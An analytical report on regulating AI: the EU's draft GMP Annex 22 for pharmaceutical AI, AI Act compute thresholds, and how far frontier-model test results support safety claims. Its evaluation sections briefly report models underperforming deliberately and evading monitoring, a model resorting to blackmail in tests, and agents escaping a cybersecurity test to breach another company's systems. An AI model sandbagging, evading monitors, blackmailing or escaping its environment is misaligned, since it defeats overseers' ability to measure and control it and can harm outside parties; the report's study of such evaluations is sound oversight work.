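Like the mole classifier that relied on a blue tint, a vial classifier might rely on a shortcut, such as the grey tray on which engineers photographed most of the cracked vials. Clause 8 therefore calls for a record of the features that contributed to each decision, and for someone to review those features before approving the results. The draft suggests heat maps, which would highlight the tray, as well as SHAP and LIME. SHAP divides the credit for an output among the input's features. LIME fits a simple model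 that approximates the classifier around one input.

A language model can write an explanation of its answer, but Drapeau points out that the explanation is just more output and may not describe the computation that produced the answer. This is less of a problem when the model only picks from a few labels, because a tester can delete words from the input and see whether the label changes.

Such a check might have helped a company described in *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, an article by compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari in Pharmaceutical Online. The company's AI tool read reports of deviations from approved procedure and proposed a risk level for each. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, and it looked for words such as "sterile". At a packaging site, where reports lacked those words, it rated every deviation medium or low,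 although some were high-risk. The quality team approved each rating because it looked plausible. Reviewers found the fault only when they compared several months of ratings by site.

Under clause 9, the system should log its confidence in each output, and the company should consider marking doubtful cases "undecided". Suppose the vial classifier has high confidence on 9,500 of 10,000 vials and makes 19 mistakes on those, then makes 100 mistakes on the other 500. A human inspector who checks those 500 could correct up to 100 mistakes. If all 119 mistakes were spread evenly, the 500 would include only about six.

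A language model's mistakes may be spread more evenly across confidence levels. Drapeau notes that the probability a model assigns to its words does not measure whether they are true, so it can assign high probability to a fluent but false statement. ISPE, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, warns in an article on the Danish Medicines Agency's views that training pushes these models to answer rather than express uncertainty. A company could measure how closely a model's confidence tracks its accuracy on the company's own cases if the supplier discloses the probabilities.

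Some of the remaining clauses suit language models better than others.

| Clause | Failure it prevents in vial inspection | With a supplier's language model |
|---|---|---|
| Describe all common and rare inputs (3.1) | Nobody planned for fogged glass | Free text has no clear limits, so any description is loose |
| Perform at least as well as the old process (4.3) | The classifier misses more cracks than people did | The same comparison applies, but few companies have measured their staff's error rate |
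| Verify the labels (5.3) | A mislabelled crack counts as a correct pass | Experts may disagree about the right answer |
| Avoid generated test data (5.6) | Artificial cracks are easier to spot than real ones | Test cases written by a similar model may share its blind spots |
| Approve the test plan and pass mark in advance (4.2, 7.2) | The team lowers the pass mark after seeing the score | Works equally well |
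| Control changes and detect unauthorised ones (10.1, 10.2) | A new lens alters every photograph | The supplier may change the model without notice |
| Monitor inputs for drift (10.4) | The factory switches to tinted glass | Possible for features such as site and topic |

Clause 4.3 is hard to meet even for the vial classifier. Suppose human inspectors catch 90% of 1,000 cracked vials and the classifier catches 93% of another 1,000. Each figure has a margin of error of 4.3 points, so the classifier could still be worse than the inspectors.

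### Why the exclusion is consistent

Under clause 2.2, a manufacturer must have and review the documentation of training, validation and testing even if a supplier did the work. For language models, only the supplier could provide that evidence. Waiving the requirement for them would have meant the lightest checks for the models that manufacturers know least about. The draft instead keeps language models out of critical uses, so patients don't bear the risk of the missing evidence.

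But the draft sets the boundary by type of technology, which is only a rough guide to the available evidence. A company might train a small language model on its own records, freeze it, switch off the randomness and use it only to sort deviations into three risk levels. The company could produce most of the evidence the draft requires, but the draft would still exclude the model. A vial classifier built on a supplier's image model would be allowed if it was static and deterministic, even if the supplier had trained the image model on undisclosed web photographs.

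The approach may fit classifiers so well because it began before ChatGPT's release. In 2021, Ib Alstrup, the Danish inspector who is rapporteur of the drafting group, proposed a structured set of questions for evaluating machine learning in critical uses, according to ISPE's *Ib Alstrup*.

### The industry's objections

In its comments of 7 October 2025, ISPE (2025) asked regulators to allow dynamic and probabilistic models, including language models, in critical uses when a manufacturer can justify them with a risk assessment. It proposed other measures for generated text, such as relevance, coherence and the Brier score, which compares a model's predicted probabilities with actual outcomes. These measures could capture some of what accuracy misses, but they don't show what was in a supplier's training data.

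The argument against requiring determinism in particular is stronger. Factories already rely on human inspectors, who do not always give the same verdict on the same vial. Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP* makes this comparison and argues that validation teams can handle variable AI systems by the principles they already apply to visual inspection. The comparison is less helpful for unannounced changes by the supplier, because a company can't measure those in advance as it can measure a model's variability, by running it repeatedly on the same cases.

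ISPE also objected to the division between critical and non-critical uses. The draft does not define a "direct" impact, and a tool that sets the order in which staff read deviation reports could count as either critical or non-critical. ISPE recommended building on existing international guidance that sorts models into three levels of impact on product quality.

Another objection was that regulators should state what they want and leave manufacturers to decide how to achieve it. ISPE accepted the principle that test data should be independent, but proposed ending clause 6.1 after the sentence that states it. This would make the principle harder to enforce, because inspectors need records such as access logs to check whether developers have seen the test data. In a separate comment, however, ISPE proposed keeping the access controls, the audit trail and the ban on copies, and extending the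 separation of staff to data collected after training. The objection is stronger against naming SHAP and LIME, since better methods may replace them.

ISPE warned that readers could confuse two meanings of "validation". In a medicine factory, validating a computer system means showing that it works as intended, whereas in machine learning, developers use validation data to tune a model. ISPE also wanted a more neutral name for test data.

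### Qualifying the person and the system together

Drapeau thinks the debate about validating language models should start from a specific person using a specific version of a system for a specific task. The company would qualify this combination against criteria set in advance, and would have to reassess it if the person, version or task changed. Factories already test people and equipment together in a similar way in an aseptic process simulation, where operators go through the whole sterile filling process with a nutrient liquid in place of the medicine. If microbes grow in the liquid, the combination has failed, whether the cause was the room or someone's technique.

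The draft partly includes this idea. Under clause 3.3, if a person makes the final decision and the company has tested the model less, the company should monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. Clause 10.5 adds that staff may have to review every output. But the draft excludes language models from critical uses, so neither clause yet allows them there.

The FDA also starts from how a model will be used. According to Drapeau, the agency's January 2025 draft guidance sets out seven steps for judging whether a model is credible in a defined context.

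The proposal lets a company measure a reviewer's skill. For example, the company could plant invented references in a model's drafts and count how many the reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds all 29 planted references, the company can be 95% confident that the reviewer catches at least 90% of such errors, because a reviewer who catches exactly 90% would find all 29 just under 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). However, testing six reviewers on two tasks with three model versions a year would take 36 tests and 1,044 planted errors, for this kind of error alone. Reviewers may also read more carefully when they know they are being assessed, much as a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

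If the model is wrong in 5% of cases and the reviewer catches 80% of those errors, 1% of the results are still wrong. This assumes the reviewer catches errors in real work as often as in the test. Bhandari's quality team saw one plausible rating at a time and had little chance of noticing the pattern. A company would therefore need to check trends as well as individual outputs. A reviewer's signature also doesn't prove that a review took place. Drapeau reports that in April 2026 the FDA sent a manufacturer a warning letter after it used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit.

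### Reopening the draft

The consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026). *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports on a talk by Brendan Cuddy, chair of EMA's inspectors' group, who said that many stakeholders opposed a categorical ban on any technology. In Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026), Cuddy explained that the drafting group had to decide whether to stop sorting models by whether they are deterministic and instead consider their impact on patients and products and how manufacturers could reduce the risks. Commenters also wanted a section on training data and bias. The draft has no such section, though it covers test data in detail.

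EMA held a workshop on these questions on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with an open day for experts and a closed day for the drafting group. The questions on its event page, *Good manufacturing practice*, focused on guardrails, which are controls that block or flag a model's bad outputs. EMA asked what evidence would show that guardrails work, how they could stay effective when the model changes, and whether any critical decisions are beyond what guardrails and human oversight can safeguard in any combination. If a guardrail is itself a classifier, it needs its own held-out test, with items from sources new to its developer.

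The final text of Annex 22 is running late. In February EMA expected to publish it by the end of 2026, but by June the date in EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) was early 2027. Under EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026), the inspectors are due to send a final version to the Commission in the last quarter of 2026, in parallel with revised rules on documentation and computerised systems. The rules on computerised systems alone drew about 2,900 comments. The documentation chapter was due in the first quarter of 2026 under an earlier plan, reported in *EMA's Plans for the next three Years*. Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online.

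EMA began to reconsider a central part of its draft guidance within a year, and it did not need a legislature to do so. The draft was precise enough for ISPE to tie each objection to numbered lines and propose new wording. The AI Act does not define "independent", so critics of that term have no such detail to correct. Still, publication in early 2027 would come about 18 months after the first draft, and OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified after about the same length of time.

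The workshop's participants also affect the result. EMA invited academics and other regulators, but the *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six topics to speakers from industry and professional associations. At a meeting in February, regulators had told these industries not to expect very detailed rules, since many questions depend on context. EMA has chosen a question-and-answer format for its planned guidance on using AI to monitor medicines' side effects, to keep the text flexible while experience grows.

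## Training compute as a legal measure of capability

Under Annex 22, a model's type would determine whether a factory may use it. For general-purpose models, the AI Act instead sets a threshold for training compute, the amount of arithmetic used in training. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is among the most capable. This presumption doesn't require testing the model, so leaked or imitated test items can't affect it.

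### Estimating the number of operations

The European Commission (2025) describes two ways to estimate training compute in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models. The first suits large dense language models, which use all their parameters on every token:

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. To predict a token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic again, which gives 2 + 4 = 6. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those the formula gives too high a figure if P includes them all.

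Leading models seemed to use around 15 trillion training tokens in early 2025, according to Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. For a dense model with 110 billion parameters, that means

6 × (110 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9.9 × 10²⁴,

or 1% below the European threshold.

The second method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The annex's calculation for one model trained on Nvidia's H100 chips uses an assumed peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%. At those rates, 10,000 such chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 23 days.

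Providers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30%. If the developer of the 110-billion-parameter model reports 9.9 × 10²⁴, the true figure could be from 6.9 to 12.9 × 10²⁴. The developer must document its assumptions, so an authority can at least see why the estimate was just below the threshold.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

ChatGPT appeared midway through the negotiations on the AI Act, when there was no agreed test for the most capable models. Lawmakers responded by adding separate rules for general-purpose models, with compute thresholds to identify them. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) calls this a significant shift away from technological neutrality, because the original proposal regulated systems by their use.

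Good evidence supported the choice of training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, shows that across 231 language models, those trained with more compute were better at predicting the next token. A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, and outsiders can check the figure against chip use without seeing the model's design. Large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply.

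But the correlation weakens as the measure of ability gets closer to what a regulator cares about. Compute predicts next-token performance well and average benchmark performance less well. Erben and colleagues say it does not reliably predict performance on any individual task, yet an authority worried about cyberattacks needs to know how a model performs on a few particular tasks.

### The thresholds in force

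| Text | Threshold in operations | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission guidelines | More than 10²³, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | An indication that the model is a general-purpose AI model | Guidance, since July 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 51(2) | More than 10²⁵ | A presumption of "high-impact capabilities", and so of systemic risk, with extra safety duties | Binding, with Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
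| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | More than 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Status as a frontier model, with the fullest duties reserved for developers with high revenue | In force in California, and from January 2027 in New York |

A dense model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach the American threshold. The order's thresholds were meant to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce set better ones, but President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term.

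Even small models can exceed the lowest threshold. In the Commission's annex, a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens took 1.3 × 10²³ operations to train, while a larger one, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, took 7.5 × 10²². The law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the Commission had first proposed 10²² and raised the figure after a consultation.

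### Which computation counts

Recital 111 of the AI Act includes in training compute any computation meant to enhance a model's capabilities "prior to deployment". The Commission's guidelines apply this to current techniques.

| Activity | Counts towards 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and other updates to the parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data (training text written by a model), including discarded text | Yes |
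| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach this one | No |
| Training a separate model that scores attempts during reinforcement learning | No |
| Failed experiments whose results only taught the staff something | No |
| Evaluations and attack tests that do not improve the model | No |
| Answering users after release | No, because it comes after deployment |

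The compute a model uses to generate its own attempts during reinforcement learning almost certainly belongs in the total. The guidelines do not list it, but their general rule is that providers should count whatever contributes to capability, and these attempts supply the data for parameter updates.

Post-training can therefore put a model above the legal threshold. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. If the 110-billion-parameter model used the same share, its total would be 9.9 × 10²⁴ / 0.8, or 1.24 × 10²⁵.

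Generating synthetic data can take more compute than training on it. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and training on it takes 6. But the Commission gives the example of a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10. If the model generates its own training data this way, each token kept takes 20 operations per parameter to produce, over three times the compute needed to train on it. All the compute used to generate the data counts toward the model's training compute if the data stay private, but none of it counts if the data are publicly accessible, because the Commission thinks such text may be indistinguishable from other public text.

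For the lower threshold of 10²³, the Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to parameter updates. California's statute expressly includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but does not mention synthetic data. The same model could therefore have three different correct totals.

### How the measure has aged

Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute. If the amount required halves every year, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10²⁴ in 2026, and a new model with that capability would fall well below the threshold. Meanwhile, the compute used for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. Three more years at 4.5-fold growth would make the largest runs about 90 times bigger.

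In response to those trends, an authority should lower the threshold as algorithms improve if it wants to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, but raise it if it wants to watch only the leading models. The Act's definition supports raising it, since "high-impact capabilities" are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues also favour a higher figure, 10²⁶, because they think thresholds work best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models and a regulator can examine only a limited number. But a model that can help with a serious attack remains just as concerning after a better model appears, unless defences have improved in the meantime.

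Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, creates another gap. Suppose a parent model with 500 billion parameters is trained on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Generating 5 trillion tokens of private text with it takes another 5 × 10²⁴, and training a student with 30 billion parameters on that text takes 0.9 × 10²⁴. The student's total of 5.9 × 10²⁴ is below the threshold, even if it has learned much of what its parent can do. If the developer had generated twice as much text and discarded half, the total would have been 1.09 × 10²⁵, and the student would have been presumed to pose systemic risk.

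Reinforcement learning counts towards total training compute, but it can greatly improve particular skills with a modest amount of compute. Longer reasoning when the model is used doesn't count. With the same training compute, a model does about 100 times as much computation when it writes 20,000 tokens before answering as when it writes 200, and it may solve problems that it could not solve with the shorter attempt.

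### Caputo's argument about the pretraining frontier

Caputo, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concluded more broadly from these developments that compute thresholds could stop showing authorities which few companies to watch. The essay's first premise is that regulators could follow AI progress because it came mainly from larger pretraining runs, which need scarce chips and give roughly predictable results. Its second is that returns from pretraining had begun to diminish by early 2025, while reasoning models kept improving. If both are true, companies will reach a "pretraining frontier", the most that pretraining alone can achieve with the available resources. The leaders would then need fewer chips for pretraining, so chips would become easier to get and more companies would reach the same frontier. They would compete to get past it by methods that regulators can't track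 as easily.

The second premise is weaker. Caputo relies largely on press reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed with their latest large training runs, and on some researchers' predictions that training text would run out. He acknowledges that others disagree. The essay also cites an estimate that the world holds about 300 trillion tokens of text, 20 times what leading models were using. If developers increased parameters in the same proportion, they could increase compute 400-fold before using all the text, from 10²⁵ to about 4 × 10²⁷. So the estimated stock of text does not by itself explain a slowdown in 2025.

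Evidence from 2026 supports part of the argument. Moonshot AI built Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same base as its predecessor, with much more reinforcement learning, though some of its benchmark gains seem to reflect fit to the tests. But developers have also kept increasing training compute. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ within months. This is evidence against a general retreat from large training runs, but not necessarily against a retreat from large pretraining runs, because compute used for post-training and synthetic data also counts toward the total.

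Counts of models above the systemic risk threshold vary. Tech Jacks Solutions' *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* (2026) gives 12 "notable" models in April, and its *Models Above EU AI Act Systemic Risk Threshold Have More Than Doubled* (2026) gives more than 30 in May. Both attribute their figures to Epoch AI. A jump that large in one month more likely reflects different inclusion rules than new models. Any count also depends on estimates, because many developers don't publish their training compute. By the time of the July 2025 guidelines, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the lower threshold of 10²³ and another 126 possible ones, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

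Caputo's worry about thresholds applies even if pretraining still brings large gains, because compute becomes a worse guide to ability whenever other methods improve models while adding little or nothing to the measured total.

### The case for a threshold

A defender of the threshold can accept most of this, because the threshold only creates a presumption. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains that a provider above 10²⁵ can ask the Commission to find that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. The Commission's guidance on agents adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. Another study for the Joint Research Centre, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model, since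 a bias in a very popular model could do widespread harm whatever its training compute. The distilled student could come under the rules in any of these ways.

The strongest point in favour of compute is that it can be estimated before training, while a model can be scored only once it exists. Developers have to reserve chips and plan a budget in advance. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers typically know whether a model will pass the threshold one to three weeks before the final pretraining run begins. The Act requires them to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing. An authority could use the months of training to prepare its own evaluation.

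The presumption may matter more in practice than its legal form suggests. Caputo points out that the AI Office can't examine every general-purpose model, so a clear cutoff will probably determine which models its staff examine. If so, the fallback for models below the cutoff works only when someone has already noticed them. Providers also have good reason to contest being wrongly included, but no reason to come forward if they are wrongly left out.

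Training compute and held-out test scores can go wrong as measures of capability in different ways. When a test score misleads, one of the conditions behind Hoeffding's bound has failed, and an assessor can look for the leaked items or the changed model. Compute is linked to capability by a correlation among models built in a certain way, not by a theorem, and that correlation can drift even when every provider counts compute honestly and correctly. Drift is easier to repair than a leak, because lawmakers can change the compute threshold, while a new pass mark can't fix a test whose answers have leaked. But a new threshold corrects only for the average relationship between compute and capability, so it still can't distinguish two models that used the same compute and have very different abilities.

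### Whether the Commission has updated Article 51

Under Article 51(3), reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" when necessary to amend the thresholds in light of technological developments. The Commission adopts delegated acts under powers the legislature has given it, so the thresholds can change without a new law. California's legislature would have to amend its statute to change its threshold.

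The Commission has been considering a change since at least the summer of 2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that it planned to brief member states on 18 September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. Later in 2025, Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10²⁶, with reviews twice a year.

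In February 2026, an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). This weakens the defence that other criteria will catch models that the compute threshold misses. Bertuzzi reported that by April the Commission still had not committed to an update, despite requests from experts and governments.

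Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts had recently held its first meeting, but does not mention a new threshold. The Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold since then. It first has to decide whether the threshold should rise with the most advanced models or stay low enough to cover models with the same dangerous abilities that were trained with less compute. The procedure is not the main obstacle, because Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object to a delegated act.

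## What test results can support in frontier model assurance

The largest general-purpose models fall under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers to evaluate models that pose systemic risk "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The article does not mention training, validation or testing data, or set a required level of accuracy. The Act does define testing data, but it uses the definition mainly in its chapter on high-risk systems.

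Both duties can apply to one product. If the recruitment firm built its software on a frontier model, the model's developer would have to evaluate it for large-scale risks, and the firm would have to test its software on job applications. The firm's test would provide almost no evidence about whether the model could help someone make a weapon, and the developer's would provide almost none about whether the software ranks nurses fairly. Many agents are not high-risk systems, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, so for those agents the evaluation of the underlying model may be the only one the Act clearly requires.

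### What the Code of Practice requires

The details are in the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which providers can use to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety chapter. Meta declined, so it must show compliance by other means.

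Signatories must assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They may use question sets, benchmarks, simulations or studies of how much a model helps people with a task. They must also do some open-ended testing for unexpected abilities. A mole classifier would have little need for such testing because it has one fixed task.

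The European Commission sets three standards for these evaluations. Internal validity means that the results are accurate within the test setting. External validity means that they are a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside it. Reproducibility means that other researchers can get consistent results with the same materials.

The separation of training and test data appears only in the glossary, in one of eleven examples of how a signatory might show internal validity. The example mentions train-test splits and canary strings, which are unique pieces of text added to test files so that developers can find them and keep them out of training data. A separate provision protects private tests by barring signatories from storing or analysing an outside evaluator's test runs without permission.

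The Code has much more on elicitation, meaning the effort, tools and prompting used to bring out a model's full ability. Signatories must minimise the risk that a test misses an ability, including when the model underperforms on purpose. Their effort must at least match that of the people who might misuse the model, and the tools in the test must match those in expected use. Testers should usually have at least 20 business days and, where appropriate, a version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

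Elicitation can change a score a great deal. Suppose a model solves a certain task in 30% of attempts. If a tester allows five independent attempts and counts any success, the figure becomes

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83,

or 83%. Both figures are correct, but 83% is the relevant one for an attacker who can try five times and recognise a success. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight companies' practices with the Code, lists five-attempt results among the methods in use.

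Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. A signatory that searches early and finds nobody qualified may go ahead without them, but must allow for the added uncertainty. A signatory may also skip outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than another model the signatory can treat as a safe reference. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks.

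Contamination could make that comparison misleading. Suppose the reference model scores 60% on a biology benchmark but would have scored 50% if some items hadn't leaked into its training data. A new model with no leaked items scores 58%. It looks weaker than the reference model although it is more capable, so the result would wrongly support exempting it. The benchmark alone wouldn't exempt the model, because the signatory must also leave a safety margin and look for other signs of greater risk.

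### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they set danger thresholds, assess models and use outside evaluators. By the time they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside involvement. Kodama and Chen explain that a developer is legally bound by its own framework and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that promised a held-out test would therefore have to run one, but the section does not require developers to promise one.

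According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier draft of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without strong outside verification, California might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

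Kodama and Chen describe New York's RAISE Act as similar to SB 53 but with more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports. A 2025 State Senate version of the bill, which lawmakers later amended, required developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. Its law, SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives 1 January 2028 as the start of annual audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed bill that preceded the signed law, bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other and bars the developer from making payment depend on the findings. Under the bill,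 the auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied.

Such an audit could confirm that a developer ran every test in its framework even if all the tests were weak, so it is evidence about the developer's conduct and only indirectly about the model.

The Illinois bill also treats behaviour in a test differently from behaviour in use. A developer must report an incident if its model deceives it in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit deception. The exception is sensible because developers would otherwise have a reason not to look for deception.

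Of these texts, only the Code refers to keeping test data out of training. California and Illinois use other familiar concepts, such as a compute threshold and a report each time the developer releases or substantially modifies a model.

### From a score to an acceptable model

Assurance is a reasoned case, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. A tempting case for a frontier model goes like this:

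1. The test data were independent of the model.
2. The model's score met the criterion.
3. Therefore, the model is acceptable.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model could help a novice make a dangerous virus. Experts write 300 new questions after training ends, keep them private and use them once. The developer requires a score below 50%, and the model scores 40%.

The test data are about as independent as anyone could make them. Hoeffding's formula gives a margin of error of 7.8 points, so the model's average on questions of this kind is probably between 32% and 48%. But someone trying to misuse a model doesn't ask a random sample of questions. Suppose another test shows that the model refuses 99.9% of harmful requests. An attacker who finds a wording that the model doesn't refuse can reuse and share it. An average over independent items suits a help desk, whose customers aren't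 looking for its weak points, but it can badly understate what a determined attacker will achieve.

The score met the criterion, but a model passes this test by scoring low, and a low score could come from a weak model or a weak test. Angulo and colleagues argue that if a claim that a model "cannot" do something doesn't state the elicitation budget, it describes the limits of the test set-up, not those of the model.

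Even a score of zero can be weak evidence. If a model completes a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, a test of 100 independent attempts has a 37% chance of recording no success. Ruling out a 1% rate with 95% confidence takes 299 attempts without a success. An attacker who made 300 attempts with the same 1% success rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The criterion also needs its own justification. Signatories of the Code define their own risk tiers and must explain why staying within them keeps risk acceptable. California's law likewise refers to the thresholds the developer uses. The 300 answers can show that the model scored below 50%, but not that 50% was the right threshold.

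The conclusion depends on facts that testing the model cannot establish, such as how many people will try to make the virus. Suppose the model raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 3%. The expected number of successes rises from 0.1 to 0.3 if ten people try, and from 10 to 30 if a thousand try. The Code therefore requires signatories to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. They must then apply a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail.

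The developer's evidence does support the narrower claim that, with these tools and this much effort, this version of the model probably averages between 32% and 48% on such questions. That claim can be one part of an assurance case, together with evidence about safeguards, likely misuse and the risks that questions about viruses don't cover.

### Which way the errors point

Leaked test data can make results too reassuring or too alarming, depending on what the test is for. A leak that raises a model's score makes it look better than it is in a test of coding assistance, but more dangerous than it is in a test of hacking.

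| Test | Fault | Effect on the result | Documented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | The model obtains the answers | Overstates danger | In 2025, CAISI reported that agents had solved hacking puzzles in Cybench with solutions from the web, in at least 0.3% of runs |
| Dangerous capability | Weak elicitation | Understates danger | In 2026, Mehta and colleagues raised Kimi K2.7 Code's scores on six benchmarks by 4.7 to 20.0 points with further training |
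| Dangerous capability | Deliberate underperformance | Understates danger | In 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when researchers told it to evade monitoring |
| Safe behaviour | Training on similar cases | Overstates safety | In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in tests but misbehaved more than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations |

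The Kimi benchmarks measure ordinary skills, mostly in coding, but the lesson also applies to dangerous skills. Anyone can download and train an open model, so testing only the released version can miss skills that a capable group could train into it.

Some results from a flawed test remain useful when evaluators know whether the flaw raises or lowers scores. If answers may have leaked and the model still scores low, the leak can't explain the low score. If elicitation was weak and the model still completed a dangerous task, stronger elicitation probably wouldn't make it look safer. A high score on a leaked test and a low score after weak elicitation are both ambiguous.

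This reasoning fails when several faults occur together. Suppose a model would solve 60% of a test's tasks with good tools, but the evaluators' poor tools reduce that to 45%. Suppose also that 20% of the answers leaked and that the model gets 95% of those tasks right. It scores

0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.55,

or 55%. The result is close to the truth only by luck, and the evaluators could not detect either fault from the score. A model that recognises the test adds a further error, whose direction may be unknown.

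Evaluators can also learn more from a test that goes wrong than from one that runs as planned. When OpenAI's agents escaped from their cybersecurity test in July 2026, they showed that they could break into another company's systems, whatever their score on the test. Angulo and colleagues caution that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its safety settings for those runs, so the incident shows that such a breach is possible but not how often one would happen.

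### What published reports leave out

Readers can judge the direction of an error only if they know how the developer ran the test. In the audit that found so few contamination controls, Angulo and colleagues also measured how often published documents explain this. They registered their hypotheses and method before anyone coded a document, which makes it harder to choose an analysis after seeing the results.

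The audit covered 41 documents: 12 system cards, 20 benchmark papers and 9 reports by outside evaluators. Two coders who had not helped design the study examined one evaluation per document, the one that produced the first capability score in the main text. This let them compare a system card covering fifty evaluations with a report covering one. They coded eight items as fully reported, partly reported, absent or not applicable. They coded elicitation as fully reported only if the document identified the harness and gave at least two further details, such as the budget and the number of attempts.

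Of the 38 documents left after three exclusions, five (13%) fully reported their elicitation budgets, and 92% reported at least something. The researchers had predicted that system cards would do better than benchmark papers, but the cards did worse by 21 percentage points. No type of document exceeded 21%, so none of the 12 system cards can have reported its budget in full. The researchers attribute this to cards having to cover dozens of evaluations in limited space. California's law allows a developer to publish its required summaries in a system card, so readers of a card that meets the law may be unable to tell a weak model from a weak test.

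The 13% figure is uncertain because the coders often disagreed. On the 29 documents used to measure agreement, they gave the same code for elicitation only 48% of the time, often because they differed on what counts as an identified harness. Kappa, the study's main measure of agreement, ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the eight items. For elicitation it was 0.10, barely above the 0 expected by chance. When one coder recoded five documents, agreement with that coder's earlier codes was 0.84.

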